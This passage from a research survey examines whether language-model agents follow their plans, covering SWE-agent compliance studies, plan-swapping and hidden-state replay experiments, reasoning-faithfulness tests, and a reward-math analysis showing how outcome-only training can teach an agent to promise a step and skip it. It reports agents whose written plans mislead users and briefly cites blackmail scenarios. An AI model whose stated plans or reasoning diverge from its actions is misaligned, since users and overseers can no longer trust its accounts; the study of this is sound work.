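Devstral-small still reproduced bugs when the plan left out that step. Its score for avoiding unplanned work fell to between 0.53 and 0.56, or two or three kinds of unplanned work per run, compared with one under the standard plan. When the plan left out validation instead, the score was between 0.63 and 0.67, or one to two kinds per run, so the model probably still validated in many runs.

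Liu and colleagues say that GPT-5 mini also kept reproducing bugs, citing the drop in its score for avoiding unplanned work from 0.82 to about 0.76. But most of this drop comes from the formula, which subtracts 0.20 for one unplanned kind of work with a four-phase plan and 0.25 with a three-phase plan. If GPT-5 mini had simply kept running existing tests as often as before, its score would have fallen to about 0.78. It therefore seems to have reproduced bugs only occasionally.

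The diagrams also show that GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that omitted reproduction than with no plan. Omitting a step from a plan can apparently make an agent less likely to take it. This is evidence that the plan has some influence on both models' behavior, even for steps they habitually take without one.

When the plan omitted reproduction, DeepSeek-V3 did almost no unplanned work, but on average it covered only two of the three remaining phases. It usually seems to have navigated, patched and submitted without validating, possibly because SWE-agent's validation step mainly reruns the reproduction script, which an agent that skips reproduction never writes.

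When the plan omitted validation but kept reproduction, DeepSeek-V3's score for avoiding unplanned work fell from 0.99 to about 0.85. Liu and colleagues call this score high and link it to the model's tendency to skip validation. But with a three-phase plan, a score of 0.85 means that about six runs in ten included one unplanned kind of work, probably validation. An agent that has already written a script to reproduce the bug may well run it again after the patch.

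The scaffold may also have prompted the agent to validate. In *ContextWeaver*'s SWE-agent configuration, an agent that tries to submit gets a message with an instruction to rerun its reproduction script if it has changed the code since the last run. If Liu and colleagues' agents received the same message, they were still being instructed to validate after that instruction was gone from the plan.

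### Adding and moving phases

Liu and colleagues then added steps to the standard plan. In one setting, the agent had to run the project's existing tests at the start and again at the end. GPT-5 mini ran them first and again after validation, but it skipped or reordered some other phases. Devstral-small covered all the phases but did not run the existing tests until after navigation. DeepSeek-V3 had the most trouble of the three. The tests produced a lot of output early in the run, and Liu and colleagues think this led the model to try to fix the test environment instead of looking for the bug.

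Asking the same three models for a closing summary barely changed their overall compliance, probably because a summary comes after the repair and doesn't interfere with it.

The reordered plan put the patch before the reproduction test. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, and its order score in successful runs was 0.75, the score it would get if one phase were out of place every time. This regularity looks more like habit than judgement, because a model using judgement would probably accept the new order for at least some bugs, such as those with an obvious cause. DeepSeek-V3 often went directly from navigation to patching, as the reordered plan required, but it did the same with no plan, so this is weak evidence that it was following the instruction.

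GPT-5 mini ran existing tests first when the new plan told it to, which is some of the clearest evidence in the study that an agent followed its plan. It also ran existing tests under the standard plan, but the new plan changed when it ran them.

### When the model cannot use its tools

DeepSeek-R1's results under the altered plans need separate treatment because malformed tool calls cut most of its runs short. The model wrote the calls as plain text instead of in the format SWE-agent expects, and the scaffold ended the run after repeated errors. This happened on 349 of 500 problems (about 70%) when the plan omitted reproduction, and on 413 of 500 (about 83%) when the plan asked for a closing summary.

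These are failures of ability, because an agent that cannot call its tools cannot navigate, patch or test, whatever it intends. The compliance formula still scores such runs. When the plan omitted validation, for example, DeepSeek-R1's failed runs covered only 20% of the three planned phases but scored a perfect 1.00 for avoiding unplanned work, because they contained so little work.

Liu and colleagues also report malformed tool calls in the setting with existing tests, and say that these prevent any conclusion there about DeepSeek-R1's compliance. That caution should apply wherever most of a model's runs end this way. The researchers suggest that even small changes to the plan destabilise the model's reasoning, but it is unclear why asking for a summary at the end should break tool calls at the beginning. Future studies could avoid much of the problem by reporting malformed calls separately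 and scoring compliance only in runs where the tools worked.

### Harder problems

SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark, so models may have seen its problems in training. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, whose designers chose projects with licences that make them less likely to appear in training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average than on SWE-bench Verified, across models and plan settings.

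Under the standard plan, the DeepSeek models spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching and often never reached validation. More generally, agents gave up on reproduction tests early and checked their patches with the project's existing tests.

In many settings, the models fixed almost none of the 266 Python problems in SWE-bench Pro, so Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 that at least one model had fixed with the standard plan. With so few problems, each accounts for about 3% of a model's average. The 31 were also the easier problems for these models, so if difficulty lowers compliance, the drop across all 266 could be larger than 13%.

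### Which causes the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues propose four main causes of agents departing from a given plan: workflows learned in training, a crowded context, benchmark contamination, and training for short-term reward. The evidence for these causes varies widely.

**Learned workflows** have the most support. Given the same scaffold and problems but no plan, each model showed its own pattern, and much of that pattern persisted when the plan was changed. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences among stronger models. It used mini-SWE-agent, a simpler scaffold whose prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether to write test files. GPT-5.2 created a new test file for 2.4% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 for 83.6% and MiniMax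 M2 for 98.6%.

Chen and colleagues then gave four of their models a direct instruction about test files. The last column comes from adding up their counts of individual runs.

| Model | New instruction | Runs with a new test file, original prompt | Runs with a new test file, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write at least one | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write at least one | 62% | 98% |
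| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 98% | 30% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 88% | 15% |

A direct instruction can override a strong habit in most runs. The habit was harder to suppress than to create, but this comparison is imperfect because different models received the two instructions and Gemini's prompt repeated its instruction after each action. The program recognised test files by their names, so it could have missed tests with other names. Still, these results suggest that learned workflows are strong defaults, and that leaving a step out of a plan is a weak way to stop a model from doing it.

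None of these experiments shows how the habits arose. Training is the likely source, since some developers fine-tune coding models on thousands of recorded SWE-agent runs. But Liu and colleagues did not inspect the models' training data or compare a model before and after training.

The idea that a plan loses influence as the context fills up during a long run has weaker support. Liu and colleagues tested it by repeating the plan every five steps. This raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance, but they report that the other models' compliance stayed about the same.

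Their figures on run size are evidence against crowding as the main cause. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small averaged 86 distinct actions per run and GPT-5 mini 38, compared with 15 for DeepSeek-V3 and 14 for DeepSeek-R1. Devstral-small had the longest runs and also the highest compliance. Across traces, compliance had a slight positive correlation with run size, at no more than 0.2. Skipping phases makes a run shorter, which could hide some effect of crowding, but a large effect should still have been visible. Researchers could test this properly by adding irrelevant text to the context while keeping the task and the plan the same.

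Contamination could affect compliance in either direction. A model that has memorized the fix might skip phases such as reproducing the bug, because it doesn't need them. But a model trained on successful runs of the same problems might repeat the workflow in those runs, and so appear to follow the plan. The lower compliance on SWE-bench Pro is consistent with the second possibility, but difficulty could explain it equally well, because the SWE-bench Pro problems are also harder. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether their findings carry over to another benchmark, but did not isolate contamination as a cause.

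Liu and colleagues suggest short-term reward as an explanation for DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls. They say this is speculation, and their experiment did not vary how models were rewarded.

### Instructions in real projects

SWE-agent's developers wrote one general plan for all bugs. Many software projects also have a *context file*, such as AGENTS.md, in which the project's own developers leave instructions for coding agents. These might include which tool to use for running tests or which convention to follow when writing code.

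Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that coding agents followed the instructions in context files well. They tested four models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 from less popular projects. Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder ran in Qwen Code, and both GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 mini ran in Codex. With a context file, the agents explored and tested more, and the average cost of a task rose by more than 20%.

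At least two things might explain why this result is more favourable than Liu and colleagues'. An instruction to use a certain tool is specific and does not require the agent to arrange a whole run in a certain order. All four models also ran in scaffolds made by their own developers, and Gloaguen and colleagues note that model providers now train their models to use the tools in those scaffolds.

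For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 6,541 commits, or saved sets of code changes, that agents had made in 268 projects outside the laboratory, along with the context files in force at the time. For each instruction that left visible evidence in the code, they had a language model write a script to check whether a commit complied. They accepted a script only if it passed a minimum number of test cases and a second, independently written script supported it.

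Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. This pattern varied by kind of instruction and by agent. Trying again can help a developer whose agent follows every instruction most of the time, but it won't help with an instruction that the agent always ignores.

The commits cannot show how the agents worked, since an agent that wrote a required test before the fix may leave the same code as one that added it afterwards. A compliant commit also doesn't show that the context file caused the compliance, because the agent might have followed the same convention without being told. Liu and colleagues could check for this by deleting the plan and running the agent again, but Voria and colleagues could not, because they were studying work that was already done.

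## Whether the written plan influences later actions

An agent whose actions match a plan might have taken the same actions without it. For example, SWE-agent still went through phases of the standard plan after Liu and colleagues deleted it. When an agent writes its own plan, the same model produces both the plan and the actions from the same task, so the two may match because they share a cause.

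To find out whether a plan influences an agent's actions, researchers have to change the plan and see whether the actions change too. They can delete the plan, edit part of it, or replace it with another, while keeping everything else the same. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses a version of this test in which the action should change when the decisive information changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Without the second condition, an agent whose actions change after any edit would seem to be following its plan closely.

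### Deleting a plan or swapping it

Deleting the plan is the simplest test, but it can badly understate the plan's influence. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) used tasks in which an agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information, A or B, first. One plan started with A, and an otherwise matching plan started with B. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first on 96 customer-service tasks for a shop.

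| Plan in the prompt | Runs in which the agent chose A |
|---|---|
| A first | 90.9% |
| No plan | 84.9% |
| B first | 0.3% |

Deleting the A-first plan changed the agent's choice by only 6 percentage points, which makes the plan look almost irrelevant. Swapping it for the B-first plan changed the choice by 91 points. If *p* is the probability of choosing A, the two results are related as follows:

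*p*(A-first plan) − *p*(B-first plan) = [*p*(A-first plan) − *p*(no plan)] + [*p*(no plan) − *p*(B-first plan)]

For Luna, the two terms are 6.0 and 84.6, which add up to 90.6. Deleting the A-first plan measures only the first term, which is small whenever the agent would have chosen A without the plan.

An agent's default choice can also depend on a trivial detail. In a separate test on 20 shop tasks, Li and colleagues reversed the order of the customer's records, and Luna's rate of choosing A without a plan fell from 97% to zero. The measured effect of deleting the A-first plan therefore rose from 3 percentage points to 100, while the effect of swapping the plans was 100 points in both orders.

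These were instructed plans, and either choice was acceptable, so the agent had little reason to deviate from them. A single sentence stating the priority also shifted choices by 87 to 100 points on the shop and airline tasks. The experiments are strong evidence that agents follow a clear instruction about what to look up first, but weaker evidence that a many-step plan guides a long run. Following the plan also didn't clearly improve success. On 15 shop tasks run to the end, Luna succeeded in 80% of runs without a plan and 76–78% with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

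### Replaying a run without its plan

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied plans that agents write themselves. They compared the model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads text. Their method, *replay pairing*, has four steps:

1. A ReAct agent starts a household task in ALFWorld. Before its second action, a message asks it to list the physical actions it will take. The request and the agent's reply, together called the plan exchange, stay in the context.
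2. The agent continues with the task. Just before each action, the researchers record the model's hidden state.
3. They feed the same run to the model again without the plan exchange. Every thought, action and result stays the same, and they discard whatever the model would have done next.
4. They compare the two hidden states at each action.

The contrast is 1 − cos(*h_A*, *h_B*), where *h_A* and *h_B* are the hidden states (lists of numbers) with and without the plan exchange, respectively. A contrast of 0 means that the plan exchange did not change the hidden state's direction.

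Across 80 tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. It fell by about the same factor for short and long plans and for all six types of task. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar drop on 20 tasks, from 0.382 to 0.068. In Qwen3-32B, however, the contrast grew over the run, reaching about 0.13 by the last actions measured. The rapid drop therefore isn't universal, but the Qwen3-32B comparison covered only 15 tasks and used longer runs, so it doesn't explain why the models differ.

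The contrast reflects more than the plan's content, because removing the exchange also shortens the context, shifts the position of all later text, and changes the flow of the conversation. A request for a plan followed by irrelevant text of the same length might produce some of the contrast. Mehta and Datta recommend testing this with filler and shuffled plans. They also warn that these effects could cancel each other, so the contrast isn't an upper limit on the influence of the plan's content.

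Another problem is that the agent's later thoughts can repeat the plan. Suppose the agent writes "I have the mug, so next I need to heat it" after its first action. That thought appears in both versions of the run, so the version without the plan still contains part of the plan. This lowers the contrast even though the plan still influences what the agent does. The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write more between actions. When the researchers removed earlier reasoning from only the plan-free version of a reasoning model's run, they measured a contrast of about 0.02 before the agent had written a plan, when it should have been zero. Any such removal therefore has to apply to both versions.

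A fading contrast does not mean that the agent forgot its plan. The plan-free version never contained the plan exchange, so there was no plan in it to forget. By the second action, both versions end with the same thought, action and result, which would bring their hidden states closer together whether or not the agent had forgotten its plan. Because the researchers discarded the model's output in the plan-free version, the experiment can't show whether the agent would have acted differently. The size of the difference in hidden states may not indicate whether the action would change.

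Mehta and Datta looked for a link between this contrast and behaviour. In 31 runs that a language-model judge scored as departing from the plan, the contrast fell below 0.05 an average of 4.5 steps before the first departure. But the contrast usually fell early, so the drop would often have come before the first departure even if the two were unrelated.

### Keeping the plan but losing the history

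In a separate test, Mehta and Datta removed old messages from the context, as scaffolds do when a session gets too long. They ran Llama-3.1-70B five times on each of 30 ALFWorld tasks under each of three conditions. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% when it kept only the system prompt and the four most recent messages, and 20.7% when it also kept the exchange containing the plan.

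The last two figures are 33 and 31 successes out of 150, which is no real difference. Both are much further from the figure for the full history, though Mehta and Datta give no margins of error because they no longer have the results for individual tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the agent needed other information from its history, such as which cupboards it had already searched. An agent that can see its plan but not its earlier actions may not know which steps it has finished. The plan might be more useful alongside the rest of the history than it was alone. To test that, researchers would have to delete only the plan and keep the rest of the history. The closest comparison is Oota and colleagues' ReAct loop, which succeeded about as often with a plan as without one.

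### Changing the reasoning just before an action

Reasoning that an agent writes immediately before acting has a much clearer influence. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, then forced the model to choose a direction. The model gave a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the action matching the reasoning, and only 0.13–0.17 to the action matching the prompt.

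Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct changed its choice every time when the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, but 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10% of cases.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a similar test on an agent that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. When the file was locked and Qwen3-8B used its own reasoning, it never moved the file. When they gave it the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked. Editing only the statements about the lock changed the agent's action in one pair. The agent seems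 to have followed the reasoning's conclusion about what to do, which is the part most like a plan.

In the same study, older text had a weaker and less reliable influence. When Qwen3-8B did not reason, it broke the locking rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command. Deleting its reasoning from previous turns made almost no difference as long as it wrote new reasoning.

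Old notes still affected the agent's actions when it did not reason afresh, sometimes for the worse. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 of these cases without its old notes and in 31 with them. When it had the notes but reasoned before giving the command, it moved the file in 21. An agent's earlier writing can therefore influence an action even when newer information contradicts it, and an out-of-date plan could plausibly do the same. However, these notes were statements of fact, not plans, and both models in the study were small.

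Swapping tests show that written reasoning *can* control an action, but not that the decision normally starts in the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden state whether it would call a tool. The classifier predicted this accurately before the model had written any reasoning, and its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

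They then altered the hidden states to push the model towards or away from calling a tool, which in one setting reversed 79% of its decisions. The reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play the song. The altered model reasoned that the volume tool must be the right one and set the volume to 100. The reasoning matched the action in both cases, even though the researchers had caused the change. But they kept altering the hidden states while the model was reasoning, so this experiment doesn't prove that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

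Okcu and colleagues' results suggest that only part of their agent's written reasoning influenced its choice of action. The agent's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, usually hundreds of words before the agent committed to it in writing, so much of the second half may have been unnecessary for the choice. But the average probability of the eventual action was only 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, so most choices were still open when the agent started writing.

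### When changing the text changes little

Other studies report that models largely ignore changes to their reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) had a GPT-4o agent answer questions, then reversed the logic of its first reasoning step and let it continue from there. If a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the new answer to be essentially the same as the old one, the paper counted this as a violation of faithfulness. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

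These figures are poor evidence about plans. The agent only gave answers, without taking actions, and it rewrote all the later reasoning steps after the change. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in those steps and returned to its original view. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still reached its original conclusion. An agent that corrects a false statement in writing and then answers correctly may well be relying on its written reasoning.

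The size of the study is also unclear. The paper describes 500 questions in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another. The three rates can't all come from 30 traces, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more, which makes 35.

Okcu and colleagues demanded an action immediately after an edit instead of letting the model continue, which probably explains part of the difference in results. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that the source of the new text also matters, using scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten changes to the model's reasoning had little effect on its actions, while replacement sentences sampled from the model itself had much larger effects. A model may treat an unfamiliar sentence as an error and correct it, so a handwritten edit can make reasoning look less influential than it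 is.

Editing an agent's written reasoning can also change its actions even when the agent doesn't follow the edited text. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot. Removing the model's reasoning changed the command to the robot's gripper in 18.6% of cases, and replacing the reasoning with gibberish changed it in 22.2%. Reversing the stated choice of action changed the command in 18.8% of cases but did not move the robot in the intended direction. The robot's actions depended on having some normal text there, but apparently not on the choice the text described, which a deletion test alone would not have shown.

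### When the task requires written reasoning

Researchers ran such tests on question-answering models before running them on agents. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler, and found signs that the reasoning might not be faithful, especially in larger models. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), both Emmons and colleagues and Sydney Von Arx observed in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

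*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared two ways of predicting a model's final answer from its unfinished reasoning. The first used the model's hidden states, and the second used another language model that saw only the text. On MMLU, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the first method could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer much earlier than the second. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at nearly the same rate as the reasoning went on. The gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap was smaller on GPQA-Diamond (0.227) than on MMLU (0.435), but it did not disappear.

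Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested influence directly by inserting an error into correct reasoning and making the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Human checks suggest that the 40.9% figure is too high, but the rate also rises with difficulty when the type of error stays the same. Changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. A model trained for reasoning carried errors through much less often, in 3–17% of cases across the three sets, so training as well as difficulty affects whether a model carries an error through.

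A model's written reasoning may be incomplete even when the model needs it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may rely both on its written steps and on processes that it never writes down. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that written reasoning can guide a model's confidence even when that reasoning leaves out what really affected the answer.

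If these results carry over to plans, a plan should matter least when it describes a routine the model already follows, such as the usual way to fix a bug. It should matter more when the agent has to keep track of something it could not easily work out again. But an agent can also follow a plan it doesn't need. Luna looked up B first almost every time the plan put B first, even though it had no need to.

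### Does a crowded context weaken the plan?

In *context dilution*, a plan loses influence as tool results accumulate after it. The model can still read the plan, unlike when a scaffold drops it while shortening the context.

Mehta and Datta interpret the falling contrast in the Llama models as dilution by later text. That is a reasonable description of the hidden states, but there is little evidence that dilution makes agents depart from their plans. The contrast grew in Qwen3, and repeatedly reinserting the plan into the context did not improve success in a further test on 30 tasks. In Li and colleagues' shop tasks, swapping the plan reversed the choice it concerned, even though the agent could first look up the customer's identity and account. Mouseli and Moayedi found that keeping all earlier reasoning was more useful in longer tasks. With sixteen turns, it reduced Qwen3-8B's rule violations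 from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the agent also reasoned before every command.

These tasks were all shorter than a coding session with hundreds of tool results, where dilution would have more time to take effect. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent one of two plans at the start, keeping its later thoughts from repeating the plan, and measuring how strongly the choice of plan affects its fifth, fiftieth and two-hundredth actions. If dilution causes departures from the plan, the effect of the plan choice should shrink as the context grows, even when both plans remain equally suitable for the task.

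## How outcome-based reinforcement learning can separate plans from actions

An agent that ignores part of its plan may have learned to do so in training. Supporters of this explanation attribute the behavior to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result. The math of such training shows when they could be right.

### What one training update contains

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible token a probability based on the text so far. *Policy-gradient* training changes the model's internal weights to shift those probabilities according to how well each run went. Suppose a run consists of plan tokens *p_1*, …, *p_m* followed by action tokens *a_1*, …, *a_n*. The run contributes this to the update:

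*A* × [ Σ ∇ log π(*p_i* | task, earlier plan tokens) + Σ ∇ log π(*a_j* | task, plan, earlier actions and results) ]

Each ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the probability of that token. *A* is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the run did than expected. The update makes every token in the run more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

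No term in this expression compares the plan with the actions. The advantage depends only on the result, and each token has a separate term. But the plan does appear in the second sum, as part of the text that comes before each action, so training can strengthen or weaken an agent's tendency to follow its plan, depending on whether following it led to success.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular version of this training called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a run gets the same advantage.

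Giving the reasoning and the answer the same advantage often assigns the wrong credit to part of a response. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) estimated the two advantages separately by having a model write several answers after each passage of reasoning. The advantages had opposite signs in about 25% of cases, both in trajectory prediction and in object detection.

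*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. A sentence in the opening plan would then get credit for every later step, including good steps that contradicted it. The reward would depend on whether the steps followed the plan only if the program or model scoring each step checked it against the plan.

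### Eight runs with the same promise

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the same bug eight times, and all eight plans begin with "write a failing test first". The agent writes the test in four runs and fixes the bug in two of them. It skips the test in the other four and fixes the bug in three of them. A fix earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

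The last column adds a bonus of 0.5 for writing the promised test, whether or not the run fixes the bug.

| Runs | Number | Advantage, result only | Advantage, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test, fixed the bug | 2 | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| Wrote the test, did not fix the bug | 2 | −1.29 | −0.77 |
| Skipped the test, fixed the bug | 3 | +0.77 | +0.26 |
| Skipped the test, did not fix the bug | 1 | −1.29 | −1.81 |
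| **Total for writing the test** | 4 | −1.03 | +1.03 |
| **Total for skipping the test** | 4 | +1.03 | −1.03 |
| **Total for the shared sentence** | 8 | 0 | 0 |

(The totals use unrounded figures.)

When the reward depends only on the result, the update makes the agent less likely to write the failing test after saying it will. The direct effects on that statement cancel out, because the statement appears in every run and the advantages in a group always add up to zero. After many such updates, the agent would still say it will write a failing test but would rarely write one.

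Without a bonus for following the plan, runs that skipped the test earned 0.25 more on average, so any bonus above 0.25 would lead training to make writing the test more likely instead of less. Training would still have no net effect on the sentence that the runs share. If the plans varied, however, an agent could also earn the bonus by promising less.

Skipping a reproduction test can help an agent fix a bug. Liu and colleagues examined bugs that SWE-agent fixed only after they removed the plan from its instructions. With the plan, the models wrote incorrect reproduction tests, then repeatedly patched the code and failed those tests. Without it, the same models skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. These bugs were exceptions, since the plan helped all four models overall. Rewarding outcomes across a whole benchmark might therefore strengthen the standard workflow in general but weaken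 it on the kinds of bug where tests hinder the fix.

A single group of eight runs, as in the example, is very noisy. Five successes can't split evenly between four runs that follow the plan and four that skip the test, so the runs that skip would come out ahead half the time by chance even if the test made no difference. Training pushes the agent steadily toward following or skipping only if their success rates really differ over many groups. If *q* is the probability that the agent follows its plan, and *s_F* and *s_S* are the success rates when it follows and skips, the expected reward is *q s_F* + (1 − *q*) *s_S*. Raising *q* increases this only if *s_F* is greater than *s_S*.

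The choice of standard deviation matters little. Cai and colleagues use the sample version, which would change the two totals to −0.97 and +0.97. Length could matter more, because the formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides each run's terms by its number of tokens. If the runs with a test were 25% longer, their total would shrink to −0.83, relative to +1.03 for the runs that skipped it. The shared sentence would then total about +0.21, so training would make the agent slightly more likely to make the promise and less likely to keep it.

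### Three relations between plan and reward

**The plan helps the agent choose its actions.** If three of the four followers and only two of the four skippers had fixed the bug, the first two totals in the example would be swapped, and rewarding only the result would teach the agent to do what its plan says. Followers are likely to do better when, for example, the plan records which of two files the agent has already ruled out. The reward also makes plans that lead to success more likely, so planning and acting can improve together.

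Even then, reward preserves only the link between plan and action, so the words of the plan can lose their ordinary meaning. For example, an agent could learn to write "check the parser" before making a useful edit to a different file. It would succeed at the task, but its plan would mislead the user.

**The plan is irrelevant to the result.** Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, analysed a single response in which the reward depends on the text only through the action it specifies. They split the gradient into two parts:

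∇ log *p*(text | task) = ∇ log π(action | task) + ∇ log *p*(text | task, action)

The first part changes the total probability of the action, summed over every text that could lead to it. The second part changes the probability of each of those texts given the action, and it averages to zero. So if two texts lead to the same action, and one announces that action while the other announces something else, reward does not systematically favor the accurate one.

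The second part still adds a lot of noise. Chen and colleagues tested a model on FrozenLake, a small game about crossing slippery ice, and found that when it wrote a rationale of up to 30 words, this part made up 97% of the gradient's average squared size before weighting by the advantage. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes a typical run of Sokoban in which only 4% of the model's tokens specified actions. A measure of the training signal in action tokens correlated at 0.537 with how much rewards varied between runs, while the correlation for reasoning tokens was about zero.

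An irrelevant plan may therefore drift away from the actions, but nothing pushes it in a particular direction. It may also turn into boilerplate that would suit any bug equally well, which gives the agent little to follow. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports that when rewards vary little between runs of the same task, regularisation dominates the update and reasoning stops depending on the task. One sign is that a program can no longer match a passage of reasoning to the prompt it came from, out of 64 prompts.

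Chen and colleagues' result is consistent with written reasoning being useful. They note that rationales give a model extra computation, and one of the models they trained did better on science questions with a rationale than without. The result applies to an opening plan only if later actions ignore it. Once an action depends on the plan, the plan can affect the reward and belongs to the first case.

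**Separate scorers judge the plan and the result.** Suppose a reader gives a point to any plan that includes writing a failing test, and a program gives a point for fixing the bug. Assume that the success rates from the example still hold and that including the test in the plan does not itself affect success.

| | Writes the test | Skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Promises the test | 1.50 | 1.75 |
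| Does not promise it | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The agent that promises the test and skips it gets the highest average reward. Neither scorer rewards the mismatch itself, but each improves a different part of the run, and together they produce an attractive plan that the agent doesn't follow. Training therefore encourages the mismatch more strongly than in the second case, where it merely leaves the promise in place.

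Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, trained agents with a reward partly of this kind. In the second of three training stages, DeepSeek-V3 rated each plan from 1 to 5 for correctness, executability and standard form, and also scored the result of the run. The design guards against the problem by rewarding adherence directly in the first stage and by considering, in the executability rating, whether the actions match the plan. The third stage drops both scores and rewards only format and overall performance. Its judge gives 2 points to an efficient success and 1 to a success with redundant steps. If the judge considered a test included in the plan redundant, a successful agent that wrote the test would get 1 point for performance instead of 2.

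### Staying close to the starting model

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Training then maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists the penalty's purposes as limiting drift in language, over-optimisation of the reward and forgetting.

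The penalty can help keep a plan readable and stop its words from drifting away from their ordinary meanings. But it compares the new model with the starting model, token by token, and doesn't measure whether actions match the plan. If the starting model fails to follow half of its plans, the penalty pulls the new model towards the same failure rate.

It also does little to stop a profitable change in a single decision. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best satisfies the penalised objective:

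π*(*y*) ∝ π_0(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*) / β)

Here π_0 is the starting model and *R*(*y*) is the reward for response *y*. If we treat writing the test as a single choice and use the success rates from the example, training multiplies the odds of writing it by exp(−0.25/β). The table shows how often the best policy would write the test as planned.

| β | Starting model kept 50% of promises | Starting model kept 90% |
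|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 42.5% |
| 0.04 | 0.2% | 1.7% |

*DeepSeekMath* used a penalty coefficient of 0.04. The table is only a rough guide to GRPO, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and, as Shah and colleagues show, uses a biased estimate of the penalty's gradient. Real training may also stop long before it reaches the best policy.

The penalty is so weak here because the model's output probabilities change little. A model that initially follows its plan half the time can switch to never following it with a divergence of at most ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.04, the penalty lowers the reward by at most 0.028, while the switch raises the success rate by 0.125. Rewriting the whole plan could incur a much larger penalty, because the penalty adds up over tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this argument about long reasoning, where the penalty for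 systematically changing the text grows at least in proportion to its length. *ARMOR* (2026) adds that the usual form of the penalty discourages outputs that the reference model would rarely produce, but not the loss of the reference model's good behaviour. Skipping a test is fairly ordinary for a coding model, so the penalty barely discourages it.

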